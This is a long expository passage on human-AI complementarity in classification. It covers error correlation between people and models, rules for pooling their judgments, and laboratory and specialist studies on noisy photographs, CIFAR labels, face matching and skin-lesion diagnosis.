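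The gain depends on informative confidence, meaning that a judge is more confident when right than when wrong. If two equally accurate judges give only their labels, the team has no basis for choosing between them when they disagree, so its accuracy stays at 80%, unless their mistakes depend on the label (as when one of them often calls dogs cats). In the model, the team also sees how strong each judge's evidence is and sides with the judge whose evidence is stronger, because that judge is more often right. If one judge were equally confident in every answer, the team could not tell that judge's good answers from the guesses.

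Guo and colleagues compared rules for combining answers in human-model pairs with fairly low error correlation. Choosing by weighted confidence averaged 82.3% accuracy. Majority voting, which picks at random when the two disagree, averaged 79.1%, and always following the model averaged 78.4%.

### When correlation helps

When two judges differ greatly in accuracy, more correlation between them can raise the pair's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues show that increasing the correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller sensitivity to the larger. This ratio is about 0.66 for a person at 80% accuracy and a model at 90% in a two-choice task. The best rule for combining their judgments reaches 93.7% accuracy at a latent correlation of 0, 90.8% at 0.4, and 90.0% at 0.66, where the person adds nothing. Accuracy rises again to 92.9% at a correlation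 of 0.9.

This happens because, when the correlation is very high, the person's evidence contains mostly the same random error as the model's but less information about the true label. The team can use the person's evidence to estimate the model's error and subtract it. This gives the person's evidence a negative weight, so a strong leaning towards "cat" counts slightly against "cat".

A practical team is unlikely to give the person's evidence a negative weight, because it would need to know the correlation precisely. People may not even discount the evidence they share with a model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats shared evidence as independent and so counts it twice. A team that never uses negative weights gains nothing from the person once r reaches the ratio of the person's sensitivity to the model's. That ratio is 0.36 for a person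 who is 80% accurate and a model that is 99% accurate. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a latent correlation of about 0.4 between people and networks, and at that level the person would not help such a team.

The formula gives larger gains when there are more labels. For two judges at 80% in a task with 16 labels, it gives a combined accuracy of about 96% at a latent correlation of 0, 90% at 0.4 and 85% at 0.7. Part of the increase comes from images on which both judges are wrong but rank the true label a close second, so adding their scores puts it first. Real teams can seldom do this, because people give one label and perhaps a confidence rating, not a score for all 16. The results for many labels are therefore best read as upper limits.

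### Comparison with a second person or a second model

To pass the stricter test of complementarity in the Gaussian model, a person and a vision model must have a higher pooled sensitivity than both two people and two vision models. Two people, or two vision models, have highly correlated evidence, so a second judge of the same kind adds little. The mixed pair's evidence is less correlated, but a large gap in accuracy between the person and the vision model can outweigh that advantage.

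Steyvers and colleagues found that a relatively narrow range of accuracies passes the test. They used latent correlations of 0.33 between a person and a model, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two models, close to the estimates from their data. Their task had 16 categories. If the same correlations are applied to a two-choice task in which people are 80% accurate, the mixed pair passes only when the model is between about 75% and 88% accurate. Below that range, two people would do better than the mixed pair, and above it, two models would.

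A person at 80% accuracy and a model at 90% reach 91.2% together, which is better than either alone. But two such models reach 91.7%, so adding a second model helps more than adding the person. If the person's and the model's evidence were uncorrelated, the band would widen to between about 66% and 98%. Steyvers and colleagues note that there are limits even in this best case.

Two models working together form the smallest ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined by a rule, and researchers have studied error diversity in ensembles for over 30 years. In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby showed that when an ensemble averages its members' numerical predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to many other measures of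 error. Apart from unavoidable noise, the expected error is the average bias plus the average variance minus the diversity. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many possible training sets, variance is how much a model's predictions change from one training set to another, and diversity is how much the members' predictions differ. More diversity therefore reliably reduces error only if bias and variance stay the same. In one experiment, an ensemble of small networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but less accurate, because its members were weaker. The formula does not hold when each answer counts only as right or wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity then depends on the true labels and can be harmful, as it can for a person and a model.

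### The claim of a critical error correlation

Guo and colleagues claim that every pair has a critical error correlation above which no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. For two equally accurate members in a two-choice task, they put this value at roughly the members' accuracy, so 0.8 for two members at 80%. With K labels, they divide it by √(K − 1), which gives about 0.2 for 16 labels at the same accuracy. They reason that members with highly correlated errors disagree mainly on images where neither has much evidence, so the team can only guess.

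The formula from Steyvers and colleagues contradicts this, because it allows a gain for equally accurate members at any latent correlation below 1. For two members with 80% accuracy, an error correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.96, where the best rule still reaches 80.2%. A gain of 0.2 points is too small to justify a team, so the conflict has little practical importance with two choices. It matters more with 16 labels. At a latent correlation of 0.7, the errors correlate at roughly 0.4, twice the supposed critical value, yet the formula gives 85% for two members with 80% accuracy.

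Both analyses assume normally distributed evidence, so the conflict more likely comes from how Guo and colleagues derived the critical value. They state in a footnote that their equation is exact only when both members are close to chance (50% in a two-choice task), and that for accurate or unequal members the value also depends on the members' sensitivities. For two members at 80%, the equation gives 3.2, which is impossible for a correlation. The figure of 0.8 comes from a simplification that is valid only near 50%. Another of their formulas, for the largest possible gain with independent errors, would raise the same two members to 97.7%, although at least one of them is right on only 96% of images.

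The proof sketch has a gap at the same point. For equally accurate members, the gain disappears when the team follows the correct member in half of the disagreements. According to the sketch, this rate approaches one half as the error correlation approaches 1, but the sketch does not show that the rate reaches one half at any lower correlation. The preprint leaves the full derivations to an extended version.

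Guo and colleagues also tested the claim on 4,000 human-model pairs, using the noisy photographs of Steyvers and colleagues. The 2,153 pairs below the critical value gained an average of 4.2 points over their better member, while the other 1,847 gained 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.8). This supports the general idea that pairs with highly correlated errors gain little. It does not establish a sharp limit, because gains that shrink steadily with correlation could produce the same two averages, and the interval includes small gains as well as none.

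The preprint is therefore a useful warning that correlated errors can remove most of the gain from combining judges, but its critical values should not be used to decide whether a team is worth building. When the two members differ in sensitivity, the Gaussian formula does give a critical correlation, equal to the ratio of their sensitivities, but it applies only to teams that never give a member's evidence negative weight.

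### When the team does not know how the errors relate

The gains calculated above assume that the team knows both sensitivities and the correlation. A rule chosen without this knowledge is not guaranteed to improve accuracy, even if both members give calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that in two-choice tasks, any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into an answer will in some situations make the team less accurate than its least accurate member, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member.

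The following invented example shows how this can happen to a team that always follows the more confident member.

| Number of images out of 100 | Person's confidence | Model's confidence | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | Both |
| 15 | 80% | 60% | Only the model |
| 15 | 60% | 80% | Only the person |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | Neither |

Both members are calibrated. The person gives 75 answers with 80% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 25 answers with 60% confidence, of which 15 are right. The model's counts are the same. Each is 75% accurate, but the more confident member is wrong in every disagreement, so the team follows the wrong answer each time and scores 60%. Calibration means that each member's confidence matches its accuracy on average over all images, but the more confident member can still be wrong in most disagreements.

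Pooling can still work, but the team needs labelled examples to learn how to interpret its members' confidence when they disagree. Peng and colleagues identify one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one member identifies only the other's obvious errors. This fits the calculation for a 99% accurate model, where a person helps only by overruling it rarely and for good reason.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a person who has their own estimate of an unknown quantity, such as the size of an effect in an experiment, and a model's estimate, but does not know how good the model is. If the person did know how both estimates relate to the truth, the model would help whenever it provided relevant information that the person lacked. This matches the Gaussian formula, which gives a gain in almost all cases.

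Byun and Wilder then suppose the person knows only that the model tracks the truth to at least some minimum degree. They look for a rule for using the model that beats ignoring it at every level of model quality the person considers possible. Such a rule exists if the model's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. It subtracts from the model's estimate whatever the person's estimate already predicts, then adds a small multiple of the remainder to the person's estimate.

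If the errors are positively correlated, a rule that adds some positive multiple of the model's estimate is safe only under this condition:

shared error < (minimum link between model and truth) × (share of noise in the person's estimates)

The shared error is the largest possible covariance between the two members' errors, and the link is the covariance between the model and the truth. The share of noise is the part of the variance in the person's estimates that does not reflect the truth. If the minimum link is 0.5 and noise makes up 40% of the variance, the shared error must stay below their product, 0.2. For a better judge, with 10% noise, the limit falls to 0.05. A good judge with an untested model can therefore tolerate very little overlap in errors. Byun and Wilder derive the same condition for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment, and show that negatively related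 errors are also enough in a broader class of models without normal distributions.

They then measured error correlations in two sets of forecasts, neither involving images. The first was ForecastBench, a benchmark with 7,383 human forecasts on questions from prediction markets and time series. The second contained predicted effects for 43 social science survey experiments. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In the main comparison, human and model errors correlated at 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the survey experiments. Both correlations are positive, so these teams fall into the difficult case.

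The error correlation on ForecastBench may overstate how much information the humans and the model shared. Rescaling the human forecasts cut their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, so much of the human error came from poor scaling. If the model's forecasts had a similar scaling error, the errors would correlate strongly even if the humans and the model drew on different information.

Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors differ more from human errors. They asked it to predict and correct human errors, reason against the prevailing view, depart from its own first line of reasoning or from reasons people had given, or use only part of the available information. The correlation fell in several cases but became negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task.

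On the survey experiments, the contrarian prompt moved the correlation between human and model errors from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's error rose by about a quarter, but combining its predictions with the human ones still gave an error about 6% lower than that of the rescaled human predictions alone, compared with 3% lower under the ordinary prompt. On ForecastBench, the same prompt halved both the correlation and the model's error, but the combination was hardly better than the rescaled human forecasts alone, with an error of 0.153 against 0.154. Prompting for different errors therefore had a weak and unreliable effect, and Byun and Wilder suggest that developers may have to train models for complementary information instead.

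These results do not show how often image classifiers fail the conditions. Forecasters and language models may draw on the same published information, which could lead them to share more errors than a person and a classifier looking at the same photograph. Image teams can also test both members on labelled images before they start and directly estimate their accuracies and how much their errors overlap, which forecasters often cannot do. Those estimates may no longer hold when the images change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients.

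## Laboratory studies that pool separate human and model answers

The members of a pooled team answer separately, so researchers can record the answers of people and networks once and then calculate how accurate thousands of different pairs would have been under a given rule for combining answers. Several studies of image teams use the recorded answers that Steyvers and colleagues published in 2022.

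### The experiment with noisy photographs

Steyvers and colleagues took 1,200 ImageNet photographs, 75 from each of 16 categories, and distorted each one with phase noise at four strengths, making 4,800 images. Phase noise breaks a photograph down into overlapping wave patterns, some coarse and some fine, and shifts each one by a random amount. The four strengths allowed shifts of up to 80, 95, 110 and 125 degrees in either direction, and people made more mistakes as the limit rose. Each of the 145 participants labelled 200 images and rated their confidence in each answer, giving 28,997 answers in total and at least six per image. Confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones.

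Five convolutional networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161) labelled the same images. All had been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers made four versions of each network, with different amounts of further training on noisy images: none, less than one pass through them, one pass, or ten passes. The versions ranged from below human accuracy to above it, and some versions of VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 were more accurate than people on the noisiest images.

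The researchers fitted their statistical model on three quarters of the images, with the true labels known, and predicted the labels of the remaining quarter, rotating until they had covered every image. The model also estimated the latent correlations, which were as follows for the lowest noise level and networks with one pass of extra training.

| Pair | Latent correlation |
|---|---|
| Person and network | about 0.4 |
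| Two people | about 0.7 |
| Two networks | 0.65 to 0.75 |

A network's evidence thus had much less in common with a person's than with another network's. The figures involving people are less certain, because a person gives one label and a rating while a network gives a score for every label. But the pattern remained when the researchers reduced the networks' scores to a few levels like those people used.

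Steyvers and colleagues made 320 comparisons, crossing four noise levels and four amounts of extra training with 20 pairings of networks. As the Gaussian formula implies, mixed pairs passed the stricter test of complementarity only in a narrow band where the two members were about equally accurate. Within that band, a person could gain more from a less accurate network than from a second person, and a network could gain more from a less accurate person than from a second network. The comparisons are not independent, since they all use the same human answers and the same five network designs, and they show where the band lies only for these networks and images.

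### What each kind of information adds

The researchers also removed parts of their rule to see how much each contributed. The first part is an error model that corrects for biases towards or against particular labels, such as calling too many blurry shapes "bear". The other two are the person's confidence rating and the network's scores. The table gives the accuracy of a person paired with a network, averaged over the five networks.

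| Information the rule uses | Noise 80 | Noise 95 | Noise 110 | Noise 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two labels | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |
| Labels and error model | 90.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 68.6% |
| Labels and network scores | 92.5% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| All except network scores | 91.1% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
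| All except human confidence | 92.8% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| All except error model | 92.7% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 72.2% |
| All three | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |

All three together add 3.8 points at the lowest noise level and 11.2 at the highest. The network's scores help most. They give its confidence in the other labels as well as in its answer, so the rule can distinguish a confident "bear" from one that was nearly "dog".

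Steyvers and colleagues conclude that human confidence and the error model help about equally, and recommend asking people for confidence ratings as a simple way to improve a team. The table supports this for a team that has little other information. A team that already has the network's scores and an error model gains only 0.4 to 1.0 points from the ratings, depending on the noise level. Whether that justifies an extra question on every image depends on how serious mistakes are. The study's statistical tests don't help with this decision because they use 1,152,000 observations, counting each human answer about forty times, so even tiny effects would be statistically significant.

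Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, reanalysed the same recordings with a simpler rule and came to a different view of confidence. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of several outcomes from a weighted sum. With two labels, the evidence for the first label is

evidence = b + w₁ × (person's signed confidence) + w₂ × (model's signed confidence)

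A member's confidence is positive if the member chose the first label and negative if it chose the second. The regression estimates the constant b and the weights w₁ and w₂ from images with known labels. A member who is often right, and more confident when right, gets a larger weight. Adding a third member requires only one more term. With 16 labels, a version of the regression for several outcomes combines the answers.

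On the least noisy images, the regression was as accurate as the 2022 model for teams of a person and a network. On the noisiest images, adding a person to one or two networks improved accuracy in every case, even though most of the networks were more accurate than people. Yáñez and colleagues then set every confidence value to 1, so that only the labels counted. The accuracy of teams with a person did not change noticeably, and teams of only networks became more accurate.

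This conflicts with the ablation table, where a rule without either kind of confidence loses 7.4 points at the highest noise level. The most likely reason is that the two rules use a network's scores differently. The 2022 model uses all 16 scores, while the regression represents each member by its choice and one confidence value, which discards most of the information about near misses. If so, the finding of Yáñez and colleagues applies to their rule and does not show that confidence is useless for images. On a second task, in which neuroscientists and language models picked the genuine version of a study's abstract, removing confidence did lower the teams' accuracy.

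### Combining a person's label with a model's probabilities

Often a team has a person's label but no confidence rating. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, designed a rule for this case that uses the person's confusion matrix and the model's calibrated probabilities.

The first is a confusion matrix of the person's answers, and the second is a calibrated version of the model's probabilities. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Kerrigan and colleagues raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme.

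The rule combines the two by Bayes' theorem. If the person answers i, the new probability that the true label is j is

P(j) = φᵢⱼ mⱼ / (φᵢ₁ m₁ + φᵢ₂ m₂ + … + φᵢₖ mₖ)

Here φᵢⱼ is the share of images with true label j for which the person answers i, mⱼ is the model's calibrated probability for j, and K is the number of labels. The person's answer raises the probability of every label for which they often give that answer and lowers that of the others.

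In an example from the study, a person labels a picture of a bear "dog", and the network gives "bear" a probability of 0.86, which calibration reduces to 0.78. The combined probability of "bear" is 0.74. The study gives only these results, so the other inputs in the table are invented to match them.

| Possible true label | Model's calibrated probability | How often the person says "dog" for such images | Product | New probability |
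|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.78 | 5% | 0.0390 | 0.74 |
| Dog | 0.015 | 90% | 0.0135 | 0.26 |
| The other 14 labels together | 0.205 | 0.1% | 0.0002 | below 0.01 |

The person's answer almost eliminates the 14 labels that nobody would mistake for a dog, and it raises the probability of "dog" from 0.015 to 0.26. "Bear" is still the most probable label because the network gave it a high probability and this person sometimes mistakes bears for dogs. If the network had given "bear" only 0.5 and "dog" 0.1, the same calculation would give "dog" a probability of 0.78, and the team would choose the person's answer.

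With two labels and a person who is 80% accurate on both, the rule overrules the person only when the model gives the other label a probability above 0.8. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore produce teams with different error rates. Kerrigan and colleagues changed the temperature of one network, which altered its confidence but not its answers. When its confidence was extremely high, the rule almost always chose the network's answer, and the team's error rate approached the network's own. When its confidence was very low, the team's error rate approached the person's. The team made fewer errors with the calibrated version than with either extreme.

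They tested the rule on the noisy photographs and on CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for 10,000 small photographs in ten categories.

| | Person's error rate | Model's error rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| Noisy photographs, VGG-19 | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

On both sets, the team made at least a third fewer errors than the person alone, who was more accurate than the network. A version of the rule that received only the network's label, without its probabilities, found no useful combination on CIFAR-10H and needed many labelled examples to find one on the noisy photographs. This agrees with the ablation by Steyvers and colleagues. When the researchers replaced the person with a second network that supplied only a label, the pair was often no more accurate than the better network alone. They suspect that the two networks'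 predictions were too similar, as the high latent correlation between networks would suggest.

The method needs as few as ten labelled images, although a confusion matrix for ten labels has 100 entries. It starts by assuming that the person is equally accurate on every label and about as accurate as the network was on its training images, then adjusts the matrix using the examples. Ten examples are too few to learn much about which labels a particular person confuses, so the result mainly shows that a rough estimate of the person's accuracy is enough when the network's probabilities are good. Ten examples also removed much of the network's overconfidence, and 5,000 did not improve its calibration further. Another version needs no true labels because it estimates them together with the confusion matrix, but it requires more human answers.

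### When both members rely on the same evidence

The rule assumes that, once the true label is known, the person's answer is independent of the model's probabilities. The latent correlation of about 0.4 shows that this is not quite true, but Kerrigan and colleagues judged the dependence in their data weak enough to ignore.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose a model's probabilities are perfect, meaning nobody could do better from the image alone, and it gives "cat" 0.75 and "dog" 0.25. A person who is 80% accurate and sees nothing the model lacks says "dog". The team should ignore the person and stay with "cat". The rule instead multiplies 0.75 by 0.2 and 0.25 by 0.8, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.57 after normalizing. This counts the evidence in the image twice, once through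 the model and once through the person.

They retested the rule on the noisy photographs, using VGG-19 at a range of temperatures and a human answer drawn at random from those recorded for each image. The best team never included the best-calibrated version of the network. The same trend appeared on CIFAR-10H. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, in which the calibrated network beat two extremes, because the best temperature can be close to the calibrated one without matching it.

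They also simulated people with different information, using photographs of skin lesions. The team did best with the best-calibrated model when the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. When the simulated person was a copy of the model looking at the same images, the team was most accurate with the worst-calibrated model. A team whose members look at the same picture should choose the temperature that makes the pair most accurate on labelled images, even if another temperature would calibrate the model better.

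### A less accurate person as the better partner

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared pairing a network with a person and pairing it with a second network. They used CIFAR-N, which contains three human labels for each of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories such as frog, ship and truck. On the 10,000 images they kept for testing, the three sets of human labels were 82% to 83% accurate. They trained thirteen networks on human labels for the other 40,000 images, including the wrong labels, and these networks were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate.

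The networks made many of the same mistakes as one another. A score measured how closely two judges matched in being right or wrong, on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It was between 0.46 and 0.49 for nearly every network paired with a set of human labels, and about 0.6 or higher for pairs of networks. Networks resembled one another more than they resembled people, even when they had different designs or were trained on different people's labels.

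When a network was uncertain about an image, people were only slightly less accurate than usual, and more accurate than the network. But on images that people labelled slowly or disagreed about, networks also did badly. People can therefore help with many of the images that are hard for networks, but networks help less with those that are hard for people.

The researchers first calculated the best-case accuracy of each pair, which they call oracle mode because it requires knowing the true label. They then tried a practical rule that keeps the network's answer when the network's confidence is above 0.6 and otherwise takes the partner's answer. The table shows the results for a network with ordinary training and for Co-teaching, the most accurate of the thirteen. In each case, the second network is the one that gave the largest gain as a partner.

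| Network | Accuracy alone | Partner | Best case | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | One person | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | Second network | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | Majority vote of three people | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| Co-teaching | 90.0% | One person | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Co-teaching | 90.0% | Second network | 94.7% | 91.1% |

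The person in the first row was less accurate (81.9%) than Co-teaching (90.0%), one of the possible partners in the second row. Yet the person was right on 72% of the images that the ordinary network got wrong, compared with 49% for Co-teaching. Kappa, calculated from the published accuracies, was about 0.10 between the ordinary network and the person and 0.56 between the ordinary network and Co-teaching.

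The confidence rule achieved only 35% to 47% of the possible gain from adding a person. Across the thirteen networks, it raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, compared with 7.3 to 11.4 points in the best case. On about 25% of images, either the ordinary network or the person was right, but not both. The rule chose the correct answer for about 77% of these images, and needed to do so for only 56% to match the accuracy of the better member. The researchers compared thresholds by their accuracy on the test images, which may slightly inflate the result.

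The comparison between partners is also less clear under the real rule than in the best case. With the ordinary network, the best second network brought the pair to 87.3%, less than Co-teaching scores alone. A team with both networks would do better to use Co-teaching by itself. Part of the person's advantage in the second column of results therefore comes from a rule that does not account for the partner's accuracy. Starting from Co-teaching is a fairer test because no better network was available. In that test, a person added 2.7 points and a second network added 1.2.

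The confidence rule is a form of deferral. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that such a rule makes the fewest possible errors only if it can identify exactly the images on which the person is more likely than the system to be right. If people use information that the system lacks, a rule based only on the image generally cannot identify those images. Pooling avoids this problem because the person's answer reflects some of that information. Liu and colleagues had both answers for every image, so a pooling rule such as Kerrigan and colleagues' could probably have closed part of the gap.

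### How far the results carry over

All these studies fit or tune their rules on images with known labels, then test them on images of the same kind. This is a fair way to measure how much usable information two sets of answers contain. It does not show how well a rule would work on other kinds of images, or how accurate people would be if they knew a computer might outvote them. It also does not show how people would perform if they saw the model's answer before deciding, since their answers would no longer be separate from the model's.

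*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a rule that needs no fitting. A person and a machine decide separately, and the team accepts their decision if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides. In analyses of six datasets, including medical diagnoses and deepfakes, this took less human work than a majority vote of people and was at least as accurate, provided that the machine was as accurate as the people. The result holds even if human and machine errors are correlated, but the team still needs to know that the machine is accurate enough.

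The human data also have weaknesses. Kerrigan and colleagues drew one answer at random for each image from the many people who had labelled it, so their "person" is a mixture of participants. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis for individual participants. The CIFAR labels are a larger problem. People were wrong on 4.6% of images in CIFAR-10H and about 18% in CIFAR-N, although both groups labelled small photographs from the same collection. Many of the additional mistakes in CIFAR-N are probably careless. Careless mistakes fall on images at random, so they hardly overlap with a network's errors, and the person is still right on most of the images that are hard for the network. Some of the difference between the person and the networks in Liu and colleagues' study may therefore come from inattention rather than a different way of seeing.

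The networks are an even greater limitation. The photographs in the 2022 experiment were hard because of the noise, and the CIFAR networks made many mistakes because they were trained on wrong labels. Liu and colleagues note that networks trained on correct labels do so well on CIFAR images that researchers often regard the task as a toy problem. Given the required rate, a person who is right 82% of the time would have little to add to such a network.

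### Results with newer models

No one appears to have repeated the 2022 experiment with current vision or vision-language models. Recent studies have mostly reused its images and answers to test new methods. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses the original VGG-19, and *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the human answers to build short lists of likely labels. *PLACO* (2026) combines simulated people with a network that is only 43.4% accurate on the noisy photographs. Each simulated person is equally likely to label any image correctly, however hard it is, so their errors are independent of the network's. The study therefore cannot show how much real people would add.

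Models still seem to share more errors with each other than with people. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared the image judgments of people and four multimodal models, which take both images and text, as part of a study on detecting synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in right and wrong answers was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. These are error correlations, so they are not comparable with the latent correlations of 2022, but the ordering is the same. If a team wants a second opinion on whether a picture is genuine, a second model would repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A person would repeat fewer, although the gain also depends on how accurate people are.

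Two recent studies outside image classification show how much the gain from combining people and models depends on the model's confidence. In both, people answer the cases on which the model is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested judgments of whether statements are factually correct. The model alone was 87.7% accurate, people alone were 75.1% accurate, and the combination reached 89.3%. The model's confidence was fairly well calibrated. On cases below the confidence threshold, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people, voting by majority, scored 71.3%.

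In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), combining human and model answers raised accuracy only from 68.9%, for the model alone, to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given about 78%. The combination rule captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was no guide to which items people would have helped on.

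## Specialists and models reading faces, skin lesions and medical scans

People in the pooling experiments labelled everyday objects such as bears and ovens, and their answers had no consequences. Forensic examiners, dermatologists and radiologists have years of training, and many already get a second opinion from a colleague, so a model has to add something that a second specialist would not.

Published studies give little information about which images specialists and models each get wrong. Of the studies that combined their separate judgements, only one, on chest X-rays, gives enough counts to calculate how often both were wrong on the same image. The face and skin-lesion studies report only the accuracy of the specialists, the models and the combination, so any difference in errors has to be inferred from how much combining them improved accuracy.

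### Matching faces

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested 57 forensic facial examiners, who compare photographs of faces and whose conclusions can become evidence in court. Each examiner rated 20 pairs of photographs from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people). They had three months and used their own laboratories' tools, as they would in casework. Four face recognition networks developed between 2015 and 2017 gave each pair a similarity score.

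The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5, and rating every same-person pair above every different-person pair scores 1. The test had 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs, which makes 96 comparisons, so the median examiner's AUC of 0.93 corresponds to about 7 comparisons in the wrong order.

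Phillips and colleagues combined answers by rescaling each algorithm's scores to the range of the human ratings and averaging the two. This method needs no labelled examples, and it automatically accounts for confidence because a strong rating outweighs a hesitant one near 0. If an examiner gives +1 and the algorithm's rescaled score is −2.6, the average is −0.8, which indicates two different people.

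| Algorithm | Its AUC alone | Result when averaged with one examiner |
|---|---|---|
| A2015 | 0.68 | No better than one examiner |
| A2016 | 0.76 | About the same as two examiners |
| A2017a | 0.85 | About the same as two examiners |
| A2017b | 0.96 | Median AUC of 1.0, better than two examiners |

One examiner with the best algorithm therefore beat two examiners. According to Phillips and colleagues, this combination was more accurate than any other pair of human or machine judges, so it passes the stricter test of complementarity. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners to reach the same median of 1.0.

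The row for A2016 is more informative about error diversity. This algorithm was about as accurate as the median fingerprint examiner, who had no training in faces, yet it helped a facial examiner about as much as a second facial examiner did, which suggests that its mistakes fell on different pairs. Phillips and colleagues likewise infer from the best algorithm's result that people and machines have different strengths. They did not report how often an examiner and an algorithm misjudged the same pair, so the conclusion rests only on the gain from combining them. Adding A2017a to an examiner already paired with A2017b brought no significant improvement, which one would expect if the two networks shared most of their errors, but also when the score is already at its maximum.

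The test was too small and too unusual to show how large the gain would be in casework. The researchers chose face pairs that were hard for students, for earlier algorithms and for examiners working under time pressure. Eight of the 20 pairs came from a pool on which older algorithms had failed systematically. Individual accuracy also varied so much that calculations from medians are unreliable. Two "superrecognizers" (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces) reached a median of 0.98 together, compared with 0.83 alone. The Gaussian formula gives only about 0.91 for two judges at 0.83, even with uncorrelated evidence. Members of the research team developed the two best algorithms, and their university was seeking a patent on them.

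An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates all the same-person pairs from the different-person pairs, but an examiner in a real case has to choose that threshold without knowing the answers. Confident mistakes have the worst consequences. Examiners gave +3 to 0.9% of the different-person pairs, which is about 4 judgements in 456, and −3 to 1.8% of the same-person pairs. Averaging with A2017b reduced these errors more than averaging with a second examiner did.

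Later research supports the idea that the strategies differ. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared similarly accurate superrecognizers, forensic examiners and ten networks. Superrecognizers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards "same person", while examiners were slow, neutral and careful with their confidence. The networks differed from both groups. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while superrecognizers mostly gave high-confidence ratings. In a plain average, a person who nearly always answers +3 or −3 will outweigh an algorithm whose scores are spread across the range. Phillips and colleagues nevertheless found similar results when they averaged algorithms with superrecognizers.

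### Skin lesions

In *Superior skin cancer classification by the combination of human and artificial intelligence* (2019), 112 dermatologists from 13 German university hospitals and a convolutional network separately sorted 300 skin lesions into five diagnostic categories. Biopsies had established the true diagnoses. The researchers had trained the network on 11,444 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. They used gradient boosting to combine the two diagnoses, taking into account how certain each side was. This method builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before.

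The dermatologists were right on 42.9% of lesions, the network on 81.6% and the combination on 83.0%. The gain over the network is about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly four lesions in 300, which a few unusual lesions could have produced. The combination had little room to improve on the network because the dermatologists were so much less accurate. If the errors were independent, only the dermatologist would be right on about 8% of lesions and only the network on about 47%. A team would have to follow the right member in 86% of those cases to match the network.

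The researchers also reduced the task to telling malignant lesions from benign ones. They reported sensitivity, which here means the share of malignant lesions detected (not the sensitivity of the Gaussian model), and specificity, the share of benign lesions correctly cleared. The combination had a sensitivity of 89%, against 86.1% for the network, but a specificity of 84%, against 89.2%. It would catch about three more of every 100 malignant lesions than the network, and wrongly flag about five more of every 100 benign ones.

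Lowering the threshold can produce a change like this without any new information. To check, the researchers set the network's threshold so that it too detected 89%. Its specificity was then 81.5%, 2.5 points below that of the combination. The dermatologists' answers therefore added a little information that the network lacked.

A larger international study in 2020 mainly tested how physicians used a network's suggestions, and found that faulty ones could mislead even experts. The University of Queensland (2020), whose researchers took part, reported that the study's highest accuracy came from combining the network's predictions with those made separately by a crowd of human raters. The university compared this result with individual experts and with AI alone, so the comparison does not show how much the network added to the crowd's accuracy.

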